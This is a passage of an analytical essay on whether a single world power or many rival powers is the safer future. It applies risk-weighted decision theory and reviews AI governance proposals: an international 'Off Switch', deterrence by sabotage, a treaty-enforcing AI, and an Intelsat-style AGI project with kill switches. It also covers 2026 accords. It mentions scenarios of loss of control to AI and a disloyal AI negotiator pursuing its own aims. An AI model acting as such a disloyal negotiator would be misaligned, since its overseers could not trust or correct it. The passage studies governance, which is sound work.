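REU = u(x₁) + r(P₂) × (u(x₂) − u(x₁)) + … + r(Pₙ) × (u(xₙ) − u(xₙ₋₁))

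The calculation starts from the worst outcome, which is the least the person can get. It then adds each further improvement, multiplied by a weight r(p), where p is the chance of doing at least that well. The risk function r rises from r(0) = 0 to r(1) = 1, and its shape describes the person's attitude to risk. If r(p) = p, the formula gives ordinary expected value. If r(p) = p², an even chance has a weight of only a quarter, so Sheila values the riskier reserve at 25 birds and stays away. Since p² is the chance that two independent attempts both succeed, the value of a gamble is then the average result of the worse of two attempts.

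A simpler explanation of caution is that extra money matters less to people who already have plenty. Armendt's *On Risk and Rationality* cites a theorem by Matthew Rabin which strongly suggests that this cannot fully account for ordinary levels of caution. The economist Maurice Allais found a more direct problem in 1953, and Mogensen's *Respect for others' risk attitudes and the long-run future* (2024) gives a version with 100 lottery tickets. People tend to prefer a sure million dollars to a gamble that pays a million on 89 tickets, five million on ten and nothing on one. They also tend to prefer ten tickets that pay five million to eleven that pay one million. Each choice comes down to ten chances of five million against eleven of one million, so no value for five million dollars makes both choices maximise expected value. Both are consistent with r(p) = p². If five million is twice as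 good as one million, the sure million is then worth 1 and the gamble 0.99, while the ten tickets are worth 0.020 and the eleven 0.012.

### One power or many, for a cautious person

Suppose that a singleton has a 50 per cent chance of a future worth 1, a multipolar world has a 90 per cent chance of a future worth 0.4, and each otherwise yields nothing. Expected value favours the singleton by 0.50 to 0.36. Weighting the probabilities by r(p) = p² favours the multipolar world, which is then worth 0.81 × 0.4 = 0.324 against 0.25 for the singleton. The preference switches to the multipolar world when the exponent in r passes about 1.56. Someone with that exponent would swap an even chance of 100 birds for a sure 34.

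The multipolar world's advantage depends on its high chance of survival. At a hazard of 0.1 per cent a year, rivals have a 90 per cent chance of surviving 105 years but only a 30 per cent chance of surviving 1,200. Suppose they must last 1,200 years, but a world in which they do is worth 2, perhaps because they have corrected many of each other's mistakes. The multipolar world then has the higher expected value, 0.60 to 0.50, but the cautious person prefers the singleton by 0.25 to 0.18. In examples like these, a cautious person prefers whichever option is more likely to produce anything of value.

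If the two worlds are equally good and nearly all the value comes after a dangerous period, attitudes to risk don't change the break-even p. It is still s, the rivals' chance of surviving that period, because p² equals s² exactly when p equals s.

In the original break-even model, however, rivals enjoy good years even if they later destroy themselves, and caution always makes the gamble less attractive. The table uses the usual figures and treats d as the chance that the future ends for unrelated reasons. If a bad singleton is worth nothing, the cautious threshold is the square root of the neutral one.

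| What failure means | Break-even p, risk-neutral | Break-even p, r(p) = p² |
|---|---|---|
| A bad singleton and a catastrophe among rivals are both worth nothing | 9% | 30% |
| Each year under a bad singleton cancels a good one, and catastrophe among rivals is worth nothing | 55% | 84% |
| Each year under a bad singleton cancels ten good ones, and catastrophe among rivals is worth nothing | 92% | 98% |
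| Both lead to a state in which each year cancels a good one | 9% | 16% |

Caution also favours dividing the future between groups. In the earlier example, ten groups that each had a 10 per cent chance of using their share well had the same expected value as a single ruler with the same chance. With r(p) = p², the divided future is worth 0.05 and the single ruler's future only 0.01, because the groups' successes and failures partly average out.

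### Pettigrew's argument about extinction

Pettigrew argues that a cautious rule may rank extinction above survival because it gives extra weight to futures worse than extinction. In his model, a donor considers four possible futures. In the best, which has a 1 in 100,000 chance, ten billion people at a time live wonderfully for a billion years. In the worst, which has a 1 in 10 million chance, just as many suffer for just as long, perhaps as slaves of a small oligarchy. The other two are extinction within a century, which has a 1 per cent chance, and a middling future, which is by far the most likely. The donor can lower the chance of extinction by 1 in 100,000, raise it by the same amount through a charity that works for painless extinction, or do nothing.

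Expected value strongly favours lowering the chance of extinction, which is worth about a billion years of extremely happy life. With r(p) = p^1.5, raising the chance of extinction ranks first instead. The happy future gets a weight of about 3 in 100 million, while the miserable one, though a hundred times less likely, gets about 15 in 100 million. The result holds for any initial chance of extinction. At this level of caution, it fails if the happy future is more than about 2.5 times as good as Pettigrew assumed, or if the donation also makes good futures sufficiently more likely relative to bad ones. For more cautious donors, these changes would have to be larger to overturn the result. Pettigrew does not recommend extinction. He expects many readers to take the result as a reason to reject the view of value or of morality behind it, and he remains agnostic himself.

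Kowalczyk and Venkatesh (2024), in *Risk, Non-Identity, and Extinction*, reply that a cautious person has better ways to prevent a miserable future, such as working against permanent totalitarianism. Whatever one's attitude to risk, they argue, it is better to reduce the chance of misery by making good futures more likely than to reduce it by the same amount by making extinction more likely. They also doubt that anyone could bring about extinction peacefully. Attempting it through war or reckless AI development might instead leave survivors in a worse world or under the control of machines. Their reply seems right, and it makes Pettigrew's argument more relevant to the choice between one power and many than to the choice between survival and extinction. If a bad singleton is the most likely route to a miserable future, caution is a strong reason not to found a singleton, unless rival powers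 are about as likely to lead to such a future.

Kowalczyk and Venkatesh also find that Buchak's theory can weaken the case for keeping options open. They imagine two planets, with a 70 per cent chance that civilisations on both become utopias (worth 100 each) and a 30 per cent chance that both become dystopias (worth −100 each). A cautious humanity finds this gamble unacceptable on either planet. It can end itself now, or first wait to learn whether it can reach the other planet and prevent a civilisation from arising there. The chance that it can is 50 per cent. Waiting only adds an option, but with r(p) = p² it is worth less than acting at once (−15.5 against −2), because the new middling outcome reduces the weight on the best outcome more than the weight on the worst. Cautious people who follow this theory may also turn down free information, so they might value waiting to learn more about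 singletons less than a risk-neutral person would.

### Bounded value and tiny chances

Beckstead and Thomas (2023), in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, imagine a dying man with a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket that gives ten years but has only a 99.9 per cent chance of working. He then offers a hundred years for another 0.1 per cent reduction in the probability, and so on. Each swap looks like a good deal, but after 50,000 of them the ticket has less than one chance in 10²¹ of working.

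Beckstead and Thomas show that any theory of how to value gambles must have at least one of three unattractive features. Under a reckless theory, any sure benefit, however large, is worth giving up for an arbitrarily tiny chance of a sufficiently enormous one. Under a timid theory, it is sometimes better to pass up an arbitrarily large gain than to accept a tiny increase in risk. Under a non-transitive theory, A can be better than B and B better than C without A being better than C.

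The argument for a singleton can lead to reckless choices. When the future grew with the cube of time, the break-even p fell to about 1 in 15,000, and larger futures would lower it further. Someone who maximizes expected value and sets no upper limit on value would have to accept a founding that was almost certain to fail, as long as failure was no worse than extinction. Buchak's theory does not prevent this. With r(p) = p², each of the devil's swaps multiplies the prize by ten and its weight by 0.998, so even a cautious person accepts them all.

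A ceiling on value does prevent it, and in the break-even model it works much like a higher discount rate. Suppose that a thousand good years are worth 63 per cent of an endless good future, the next thousand 63 per cent of what remains, and so on. If a bad singleton is worthless, the break-even p rises from 9 to 52 per cent, exactly as it would if the discount rate rose by 0.1 percentage points. But Beckstead and Thomas, like MacAskill and Assadi, doubt that value also has a floor. If there is a ceiling but no floor, and each bad year is initially as bad as a good one is good, the break-even p is about 96 per cent.

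Timid theories also have strange consequences. Beckstead and Thomas point out that the best action now could depend on events in remote parts of space and time that nobody can influence. If value has a ceiling, for example, the success of a distant alien civilisation might leave little for humanity to add.

Another way to avoid recklessness is to ignore very small probabilities, but this works badly for recurring risks. Someone who ignored every chance below 1 in 10,000 would disregard a hazard with a 1 in 100,000 chance of occurring each year, although the chance adds up to about 10 per cent over ten thousand years. If they counted the risk by the millennium instead of by the year, they would no longer ignore it.

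### Worst-case rules

Maximin, the most cautious rule, chooses the option whose worst possible outcome is least bad. If only a singleton could become an everlasting torture state, maximin would reject it even if the chance were one in a billion and rivals were nearly certain to destroy themselves. If rivals could end up in the same state, maximin would rank the two options equally, however different the probabilities. It is therefore a poor guide when both options have terrible possible outcomes.

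In *Weighing the risks of climate change*, Buchak proposes giving worse outcomes more weight while still giving some to better ones. Her approach is an alternative to the Precautionary Principle, which holds that the possibility of serious harm justifies preventive action without proof that the harm will occur. It often leads to similar policies but also takes account of the downsides of precaution. According to Mogensen, she suggests that caring five times as much about the worse half of the possibilities as about the better half is close to the limit of reasonable caution. That implies r(0.5) = 1/6, or an exponent of about 2.6. Even at this limit, the break-even p is only about 40 per cent if a bad singleton is worthless. Reasonable caution alone therefore does not rule out the gamble, though it nearly does if a bad singleton is much worse than nothing.

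### When nobody knows the probabilities

All of these calculations need probabilities, and nobody knows the chance that a singleton would be good or the hazard among rivals. One could average over the plausible values, as earlier calculations did, or, more pessimistically, judge each option by its least favourable plausible value.

Suppose that the chance of a good singleton is either 20 or 80 per cent, that the multipolar hazard is either 0.001 or 0.1 per cent a year, and that the two values are equally plausible in each case. If a bad singleton is worthless, averaging makes each world worth 5,000 good years. A pessimist, who assumes the worse value in each case, compares 2,000 good years under a singleton with 909 among rivals and chooses the singleton. If each bad year cancels a good one, the pessimist compares −6,000 with 909 and chooses the rivals. Pessimism about unknown probabilities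 therefore does not consistently favour either side, and the choice here depends on how bad a bad singleton would be.

People may also assign different probabilities given the same evidence. In *Utilitarianism and risk* (2023), Pettigrew imagines choosing for two people between a sure total benefit of 2 and a bet that pays 5 if the stock market rises and nothing otherwise. Asa puts the chance of a rise at 50 per cent and prefers the bet, while Bea puts it at 25 per cent and prefers the sure benefit. A theory of what is valuable cannot determine whose figure to use, and Pettigrew suggests choosing a probability that one can justify to everybody affected, perhaps some combination of theirs.

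Governments would probably disagree about whether a singleton would be good, because each would have more faith in one that it led. If American officials thought an American singleton 80 per cent likely to be good and Chinese officials thought it 20 per cent likely, the average would be 50 per cent. But if the United States acted alone, it would rely on its own estimate of 80 per cent, and everyone else would have to live with the result.

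### Whose caution should count

Pettigrew compares choosing for others to leading eight climbers roped together. The leader reaches a dangerous stretch where a fall would drag everyone down with her, and she has no time to consult them. She knows that five would go on and three would rather turn back, although they all agree on the odds and on what the summit is worth. Pettigrew thinks she should turn back, because a person who exposes others to harm should give more weight to the cautious among them. Buchak goes further and says that anyone who does not know another person's attitude to risk should assume the most cautious reasonable one. Pettigrew finds this too strict, because he thinks a government may build nuclear power stations even if some reasonable citizens consider the risk too great.

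On either principle, someone who founded a singleton could not rely on their own willingness to take risks, because the decision would bind billions of people, most of whom are probably averse to risk. But humanity, unlike the climbers, cannot retreat to safety. Nobody has consented to the yearly risk of catastrophe in a world of rivals either, and giving every objector a veto would leave that risk in place.

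Kowalczyk and Venkatesh think a duty not to impose significant risks of harm on people without their consent explains the climbing example better than any duty to adopt other people's caution. It would also explain why a doctor may perform a risky but promising operation on a patient who has agreed to it, even without knowing how cautious the patient is. On this view, the main objection to one state's founding a singleton is that other people have not consented. A treaty would partly meet the objection, at least where governments represent their people.

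Another example in *Utilitarianism and risk* closely resembles a contest between two blocs, though Pettigrew does not apply it to one. One option gives two people a benefit of 2 each, and the alternative is a bet that gives one of them 5 and the other nothing. The bet produces a total of 5 instead of 4 whoever wins, so someone who cares only about the total must choose it, however cautious they are. But if each person has an even chance of winning and both have the risk function r(p) = p², the bet is worth only 1.25 to each, and both would prefer the certain 2. If the two people were rival blocs, each would prefer coexistence to a fight for supremacy, while someone who cared only about the total benefit would want them to fight.

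Mogensen argues that respect for people's attitudes to risk cannot permit anyone to override a preference they all share. Pettigrew replies that the chooser has to justify the risk function to them, but not necessarily the choice. Mogensen finds this unpersuasive, because in such cases the chooser would reach the same verdict with any risk function and so would take no account of theirs.

Future generations are harder to include. Mogensen points out that nobody can calculate a person's prospects under a gamble if the person would not exist in some of its outcomes, and most future people would exist under only one of the two world orders. He concludes that respect for others' attitudes to risk may give little guidance about the long-run future, although the welfare of future people still matters for other reasons.

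Kowalczyk and Venkatesh add that a choice can shape the attitudes of the people it affects. They imagine a woman who could have a child now, with an even chance of a very happy or a very unhappy life, or wait and have a different child, whose life would certainly be satisfactory. The earlier child would grow up cautious and think that waiting was the better choice, while the later child would grow up bold and think the opposite. A singleton that could design its subjects could give them all a taste for risk, so their approval would not be evidence that its founders were entitled to take the gamble.

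## Arrangements between one power and many

Someone unwilling to risk either a permanent ruler or unrestrained rivals may look for something in between. Governments could concentrate a few kinds of power and leave the rest divided. Several writers have proposed ways to do this, but most of their arrangements recreate the danger of a singleton on a smaller scale.

The break-even model gives a limit on how large that danger can be before the arrangement is no longer worth having. Suppose an arrangement removes nine tenths of the usual hazard of 0.1 per cent a year. The multipolar world is then worth 5,000 good years instead of 909, and the break-even p for founding a singleton rises from 9 to 50 per cent. But the arrangement might become a permanent bad singleton. If that singleton were worth nothing, the arrangement would be worth having as long as the yearly chance of this was below 0.09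 per cent, which is the hazard it removes. If each bad year cancelled a good one, the limit would be about 0.0075 per cent, or 1 in 13,000 a year.

### Policing only the most dangerous technology

Bostrom's case for global governance seemed to call for less than a singleton, perhaps only a body with authority over a few weapons. The most developed proposal of this limited kind for AI is *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), by Peter Barnett and Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit. They propose that governments build an "Off Switch", the technical, legal and institutional capacity to stop dangerous AI development everywhere. Governments could build it before they agreed on whether to use it. Training a leading system takes many thousands of advanced chips, so inspectors could find the chips and check how they were being used. Barnett and Scher hope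 the Off Switch would lead to a worldwide halt, perhaps for decades, until researchers had good reason to think that continuing was safe.

They compare this plan with three other futures and rate how much of each danger remains.

| Scenario | Loss of control to AI | Misuse | War | Bad lock-in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off Switch and halt | Low | Low | Low | Medium |
| American national project that races for supremacy | High | Low | High | High |
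| Light regulation, roughly as now | High | High | Medium | Medium |
| States deter each other by threatening sabotage | Medium | Low | High | Medium |

The ratings are the judgement of two people who think superintelligence built soon would by default escape human control. Someone more hopeful about alignment would lower the ratings in the first column for the other scenarios, though probably not the ratings for war. Barnett and Scher admit that the Off Switch would be difficult to build and is not a complete strategy. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) drafted a treaty along these lines in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They think it would work technically if states adopted it today, but that new methods of building AI could weaken it and that the political will does not yet exist.

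A narrow enforcer may have to broaden its reach over time. Suppose better algorithms cut the computation needed for a given system to a third every year. After five years, a system that once needed 10²⁷ operations would need about 4 × 10²⁴, so inspectors would have to watch computers 243 times smaller. Eventually they would have to watch ordinary laboratories or accept that the ban no longer worked.

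Forbidding fewer things would keep the enforcer's task small. Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026) includes a proposal to restrict only the most dangerous abilities, above all the ability to automate AI research, and to encourage others, such as forecasting and ethical deliberation. The proposal describes its technical feasibility as uncertain. Skill at programming and reasoning probably helps with both the restricted and the encouraged abilities, so it may be hard to train one kind without the other. Even successful enforcement of these limits would not cover nuclear arsenals, so much of the danger of war would remain.

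### Deterrence by sabotage

Rivals might also restrain each other without an enforcer. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, 2025) describes a regime called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. Each state watches the others' AI projects. If one project seems about to give its owner a decisive advantage, rivals disable it, first by covert means such as cyberattacks and, as a last resort, by bombing data centres. A state that expects this has little reason to seek such an advantage.

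Sabotage has to succeed before the rival's project does, unlike nuclear deterrence, which threatens punishment after an attack. Barnett and Scher point out that for sabotage to work, AI projects must be secure enough to keep terrorists from stealing their systems, yet open enough for rival states to see their progress and damage them. Both conditions probably hold while training takes enormous data centres, but they might fail if progress came to depend mainly on software.

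States would also act on false alarms. Suppose that a state makes a real bid for supremacy in one year out of fifty, that spies detect nine in ten of these bids, and that they raise a false alarm in 5 per cent of other years. Nearly three quarters of all alarms would be false. If rivals attacked after every alarm, and one attack in a hundred led to an unrecoverable war, the regime would add about 0.07 per cent a year to the hazard, which is two thirds of the total hazard in the original illustration.

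Sabotage therefore lowers the danger that one state seizes supremacy, but makes crises more frequent. It may be most useful as a transitional stage, and Barnett and Scher ask how states might move from it to an agreement with verification. Governments that can monitor a rival well enough to know when to strike can probably also check whether it is keeping a promise.

### A treaty with a machine to keep it

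*AI 2027*, a scenario published in 2025 by the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues, describes a treaty enforced without threats. Superintelligent systems in the United States and China negotiate the terms, then jointly design a new AI, Consensus-1, whose overriding aim is to enforce them. Neither government can change that aim by giving later orders or retraining the AI, so neither can cheat. This is the unbreakable treaty from the earlier hard case, and it would remove most of the danger of war between the two countries.

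The people on each side would have to trust the AI that negotiated for them. In the scenario, the American system, Safer-4, is aligned and the Chinese one, DeepCent-2, is not, so China's negotiator has aims of its own. If each system had an independent 90 per cent chance of being loyal, there would be a 19 per cent chance that at least one was not. Officials could hardly detect disloyalty themselves, and the obvious experts to consult would be the same two systems. The treaty also comes too late to protect anyone during the race to build the systems that design it.

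An expiry date might limit the harm from mistakes in the treaty. In an essay on better futures for Forethought, MacAskill recommends that major new laws and institutions lapse after, for example, 20 years unless people reauthorise them, or after a set amount of computation if AI speeds up the pace of change. He quotes Thomas Jefferson's view that every constitution naturally expires after 19 years. But two armed powers would prepare for the day the treaty ended, and the one that expected to be stronger by then would have little reason to renew it. A permanent treaty avoids this problem but makes any errors in its text permanent.

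### Mutual restraint

The political scientist Daniel Deudney argues in *Bounding Power* (2007) that there is a third way to organise a group of states, besides anarchy and hierarchy. In this arrangement, which he calls negarchy, the members bind one another so that no member, and no authority above them, can dominate. His main example is the United States from 1787 to 1861. The states gave up the right to wage war independently but kept their militias. The Constitution divided federal powers among separate branches, and as late as 1860 the federal army had only about 16,000 soldiers for a population of 31 million.

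Deudney thinks that people need protection both from the absence of government and from too much of it, and that the reach of weapons determines how many people must share a government. By this reasoning, nuclear weapons require one that covers the whole planet. But he thinks a world state that held all of them would be the most dangerous form of hierarchy, so he favours a union in which states restrain one another's arsenals and no one can use the weapons alone. He and Devanshu Singh later wrote about superintelligence and republican constitutionalism in *Bounding Superpowers* (2024), which Rendall and colleagues cite among warnings that the first to build superintelligence could take over the world.

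The American union also shows the weaknesses of mutual restraint. It protected slavery for more than seventy years, and when the states could no longer compromise over slavery, they fought a war that killed at least 600,000 soldiers and left the federal government much stronger. Mutual restraint can thus preserve an evil that a single power might have abolished, and it can fail through secession as well as conquest. Still, the union kept armed states mostly at peace with one another for three generations, nearly as long as rival nuclear powers have coexisted.

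### A shared project with an end date

For AI, mutual restraint would mean that no government could use the most powerful systems alone. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026), by MacAskill and Hadshar, describes how an AGI project might become a world government and recommends six features that would make the result less dangerous. Governments should lead the project, several of them should share it, and all of them should be democracies. The arrangement should be explicitly temporary, its members should have fixed and weighted votes, and outsiders should receive real benefits and guarantees. MacAskill and Hadshar hold these views weakly, claiming only that the prospect of an accidental world government makes each feature more attractive.

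They would keep companies from leading because corporate boards were not meant to govern political power, and an AI that answers to a chief executive could make him an autocrat. They prefer democracies to a global vote partly because moving from one ruler to a hundred million represented people increases representation by eight orders of magnitude, while moving from hundreds of millions to eight billion adds only one. This is a crude measure of moral diversity, since the people left out may hold values that nobody included holds. They also cite a survey in 24 countries, in which 64 per cent of people thought rule by a strong leader or the army would be a good way to govern. In the countries most likely to join such a project, the figure was 31 per cent.

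Fixed voting weights guard against population growth. After AGI, a country might multiply its citizens very quickly, as digital minds or with artificial wombs, and could then take over the project if each person had one vote. If each country had one vote, about a hundred small states would each have at least a hundred times as much power per person as the United States. Fixed weights avoid both problems, although MacAskill and Hadshar admit that the weights could become badly disproportionate over time.

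Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) turns these principles into a draft treaty modelled on Intelsat, the international organisation that built the first global network of communications satellites. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) argues that Intelsat is a better precedent than the Manhattan Project because AGI will probably have mainly commercial uses.

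The nine founders would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. The first five already share intelligence, and the other four are essential to making advanced chips. The project would hire one or more companies to build AGI. Members would need the project's approval for any other training run above 10²⁷ operations, and would have to show that the resulting system could not meaningfully automate AI research.

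The United States would hold 52 per cent of the equity, the other founders 15 per cent together, and countries in good standing 10 per cent. Later members could buy the remaining 23 per cent. Votes would follow equity, so the United States would decide ordinary questions alone. Major decisions, such as setting the AI's values, releasing a model or changing the treaty, would need two thirds of the votes and the consent of two thirds of the founders.

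The second condition matters more. The founders together hold 67 per cent, barely two thirds. Companies may buy equity but cannot vote, so if they bought all of the 23 per cent on sale, the United States alone would have more than two thirds of the remaining votes, but it would still need five other founders to agree. If each national leader has an independent 20 per cent chance of wanting an autocracy, as MacAskill and Hadshar assume for illustration, the chance that an American leader and at least five of the other eight founders' leaders would want one is about 0.2 per cent.

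An American leader might ignore the votes, since half of the data centres would be on American soil. The draft has two defences against this. Every founder's leadership would have access to kill switches for the data centres, and each founder would hold part of the encrypted model weights, so that unlocking them would take six founders. If a leader had a 20 per cent chance of attempting a seizure, these defences would have to stop at least three in four attempts to keep the risk within the 5 per cent that the earlier model allowed a caretaker. Nobody has tested these defences against a state that controls the buildings, and the weights must be unlocked somewhere for the system to run. A kill switch that any founder could use would also let one government shut down everyone's AI, or threaten to.

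Forethought expects the United States to accept such limits in return for money, foreign talent and a secure supply of chips. The other founders could also threaten to withhold chipmaking machines, but the threat would be serious only if everybody believed that AGI was close.

A non-member country that did not train forbidden systems or attack the members would be in good standing. It would get cheap access to the AI, the right to trade in AI products, a share of the profits and a promise that nobody would use AI to violate its sovereignty. Countries not in good standing would lose all AI-related trade. The draft encourages China to join, though not as a founder, and leaves Taiwan out of the founding group to make that easier. These promises should make outsiders less inclined to steal the system or bomb it. But the project might soon be too strong for anyone to hold it to its word, and China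 would have to decide whether to believe the promises before it became that strong. The arrangement would reduce racing among democracies and the risk of a single autocrat, but would do less to prevent war with countries that stayed out.

### Would a temporary power step down?

The draft treaty is explicitly interim. The members must make definitive arrangements within five years of AGI or by 2045, whichever comes first, because people will probably design a better world government with more thought and help from AI.

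Intelsat is an encouraging but limited precedent. It began under interim agreements in 1964, and negotiations for permanent ones started after five years and took effect four years later. The United States held about 61 per cent of the votes at the start, and the permanent agreements allowed no member more than 40. But it gave up only votes in a satellite company, and kept its army, its own satellites and every other source of its power.

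Emergency rulers have a mixed record. For about three centuries, Roman dictators stepped down within six months, while the Senate and leading families kept their own power. Once soldiers were loyal to their generals, Sulla took the office without a time limit, though he later resigned, and Caesar took it for life. The outcome seems to have depended on whether anyone could make the ruler leave. In the extreme case MacAskill and Hadshar describe, nobody outside an AGI project could do this, so restraint would have to come from project members who could still stop one another.

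The draft gives the United States, the strongest member, a reason to delay. It sets a deadline but does not say what happens if the members miss it, and any change to the treaty is a major decision, which the United States could block with its 52 per cent. If the interim rules continued, the United States could keep its majority by refusing every alternative. If the project shut down instead, the members might compromise to avoid a new race, but they would also risk starting one. A third default would gradually move votes from the strongest member to the others until they all agreed. This seems safest, as long as the machines follow the schedule and no member can rewrite it.

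### What rivals managed in 2026

All of these arrangements need rivals to agree on something before anyone can enforce it. In September 2026, Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which called for outside evaluators inside AI companies, industry-wide coordination on the pace of progress, and global cooperation. Anthropic promised on its own to admit evaluators, and the news agency ANI reported that Sam Altman pledged the same for OpenAI. A company can admit evaluators whatever its rivals do, so these promises are only weak evidence of whether rivals could agree to slow down together.

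On 29 September, six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the Trump administration's name for AI. According to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), the one-page text is voluntary. Companies are to monitor their models for dangers such as hacking, set up internal teams to check the monitoring, hire outside auditors, and have a committee of independent directors review the results. Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) notes that the accord has no formal enforcement, although President Trump called it "morally binding". In December, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*, the signatories agreed to have the internal team and the auditor in place by 31 December and minimum standards for their controls by 31 January 2027.

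The dates make it easier to see who has kept the promise. But the accord limits neither the speed of development nor what the companies may build. It is also a poor test of cooperation without a ruler, because the companies are governed by one. Baker Botts also reports that the Federal Trade Commission is investigating several AI companies, and that a new federal task force is considering how existing liability laws apply to them.

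The United States and China have no such authority above them. In September they agreed to hold a regular dialogue on AI and set up a channel for reporting AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes nearly identical statements from both governments. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Vice-Premier He Lifeng had led the first round of talks, and a Taiwanese report, UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, gave 27 November as the date of the next. According to Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary*, Bessent said the talks were meant to prevent misunderstandings, share good practice in testing advanced models and keep human judgement in control.

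Trump and Xi Jinping met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports Bessent's statement after the meeting that they had agreed no major military operation should begin without human involvement. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* found no mention of this in any written statement from the talks. Neither government has explained how anyone would check compliance, and TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* reports that they have not yet decided which operations count as major. The same week, the US Commerce Department tightened China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese firms rent in other countries. Bessent said the best defence against dangerous Chinese models was for American laboratories to keep their lead.

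So far the two governments have agreed on matters where neither has to give up much. Neither gains from a war that a machine starts by mistake, just as neither superpower would have gained from an accidental launch in the Cold War. They have kept competing where one of them might gain an advantage, and Trump has declared that he opposes "any form of globalist regulation", which would presumably rule out an international Off Switch for now. A channel for incidents may still be a useful beginning. Washington and Moscow set up their hotline in 1963, within a year of the Cuban missile crisis. They signed their first treaty limiting long-range missiles nine years later, and did not agree to inspect each other's missile sites until 1987. An intelligence explosion of the kind MacAskill expects would leave much less time to reach such agreements.
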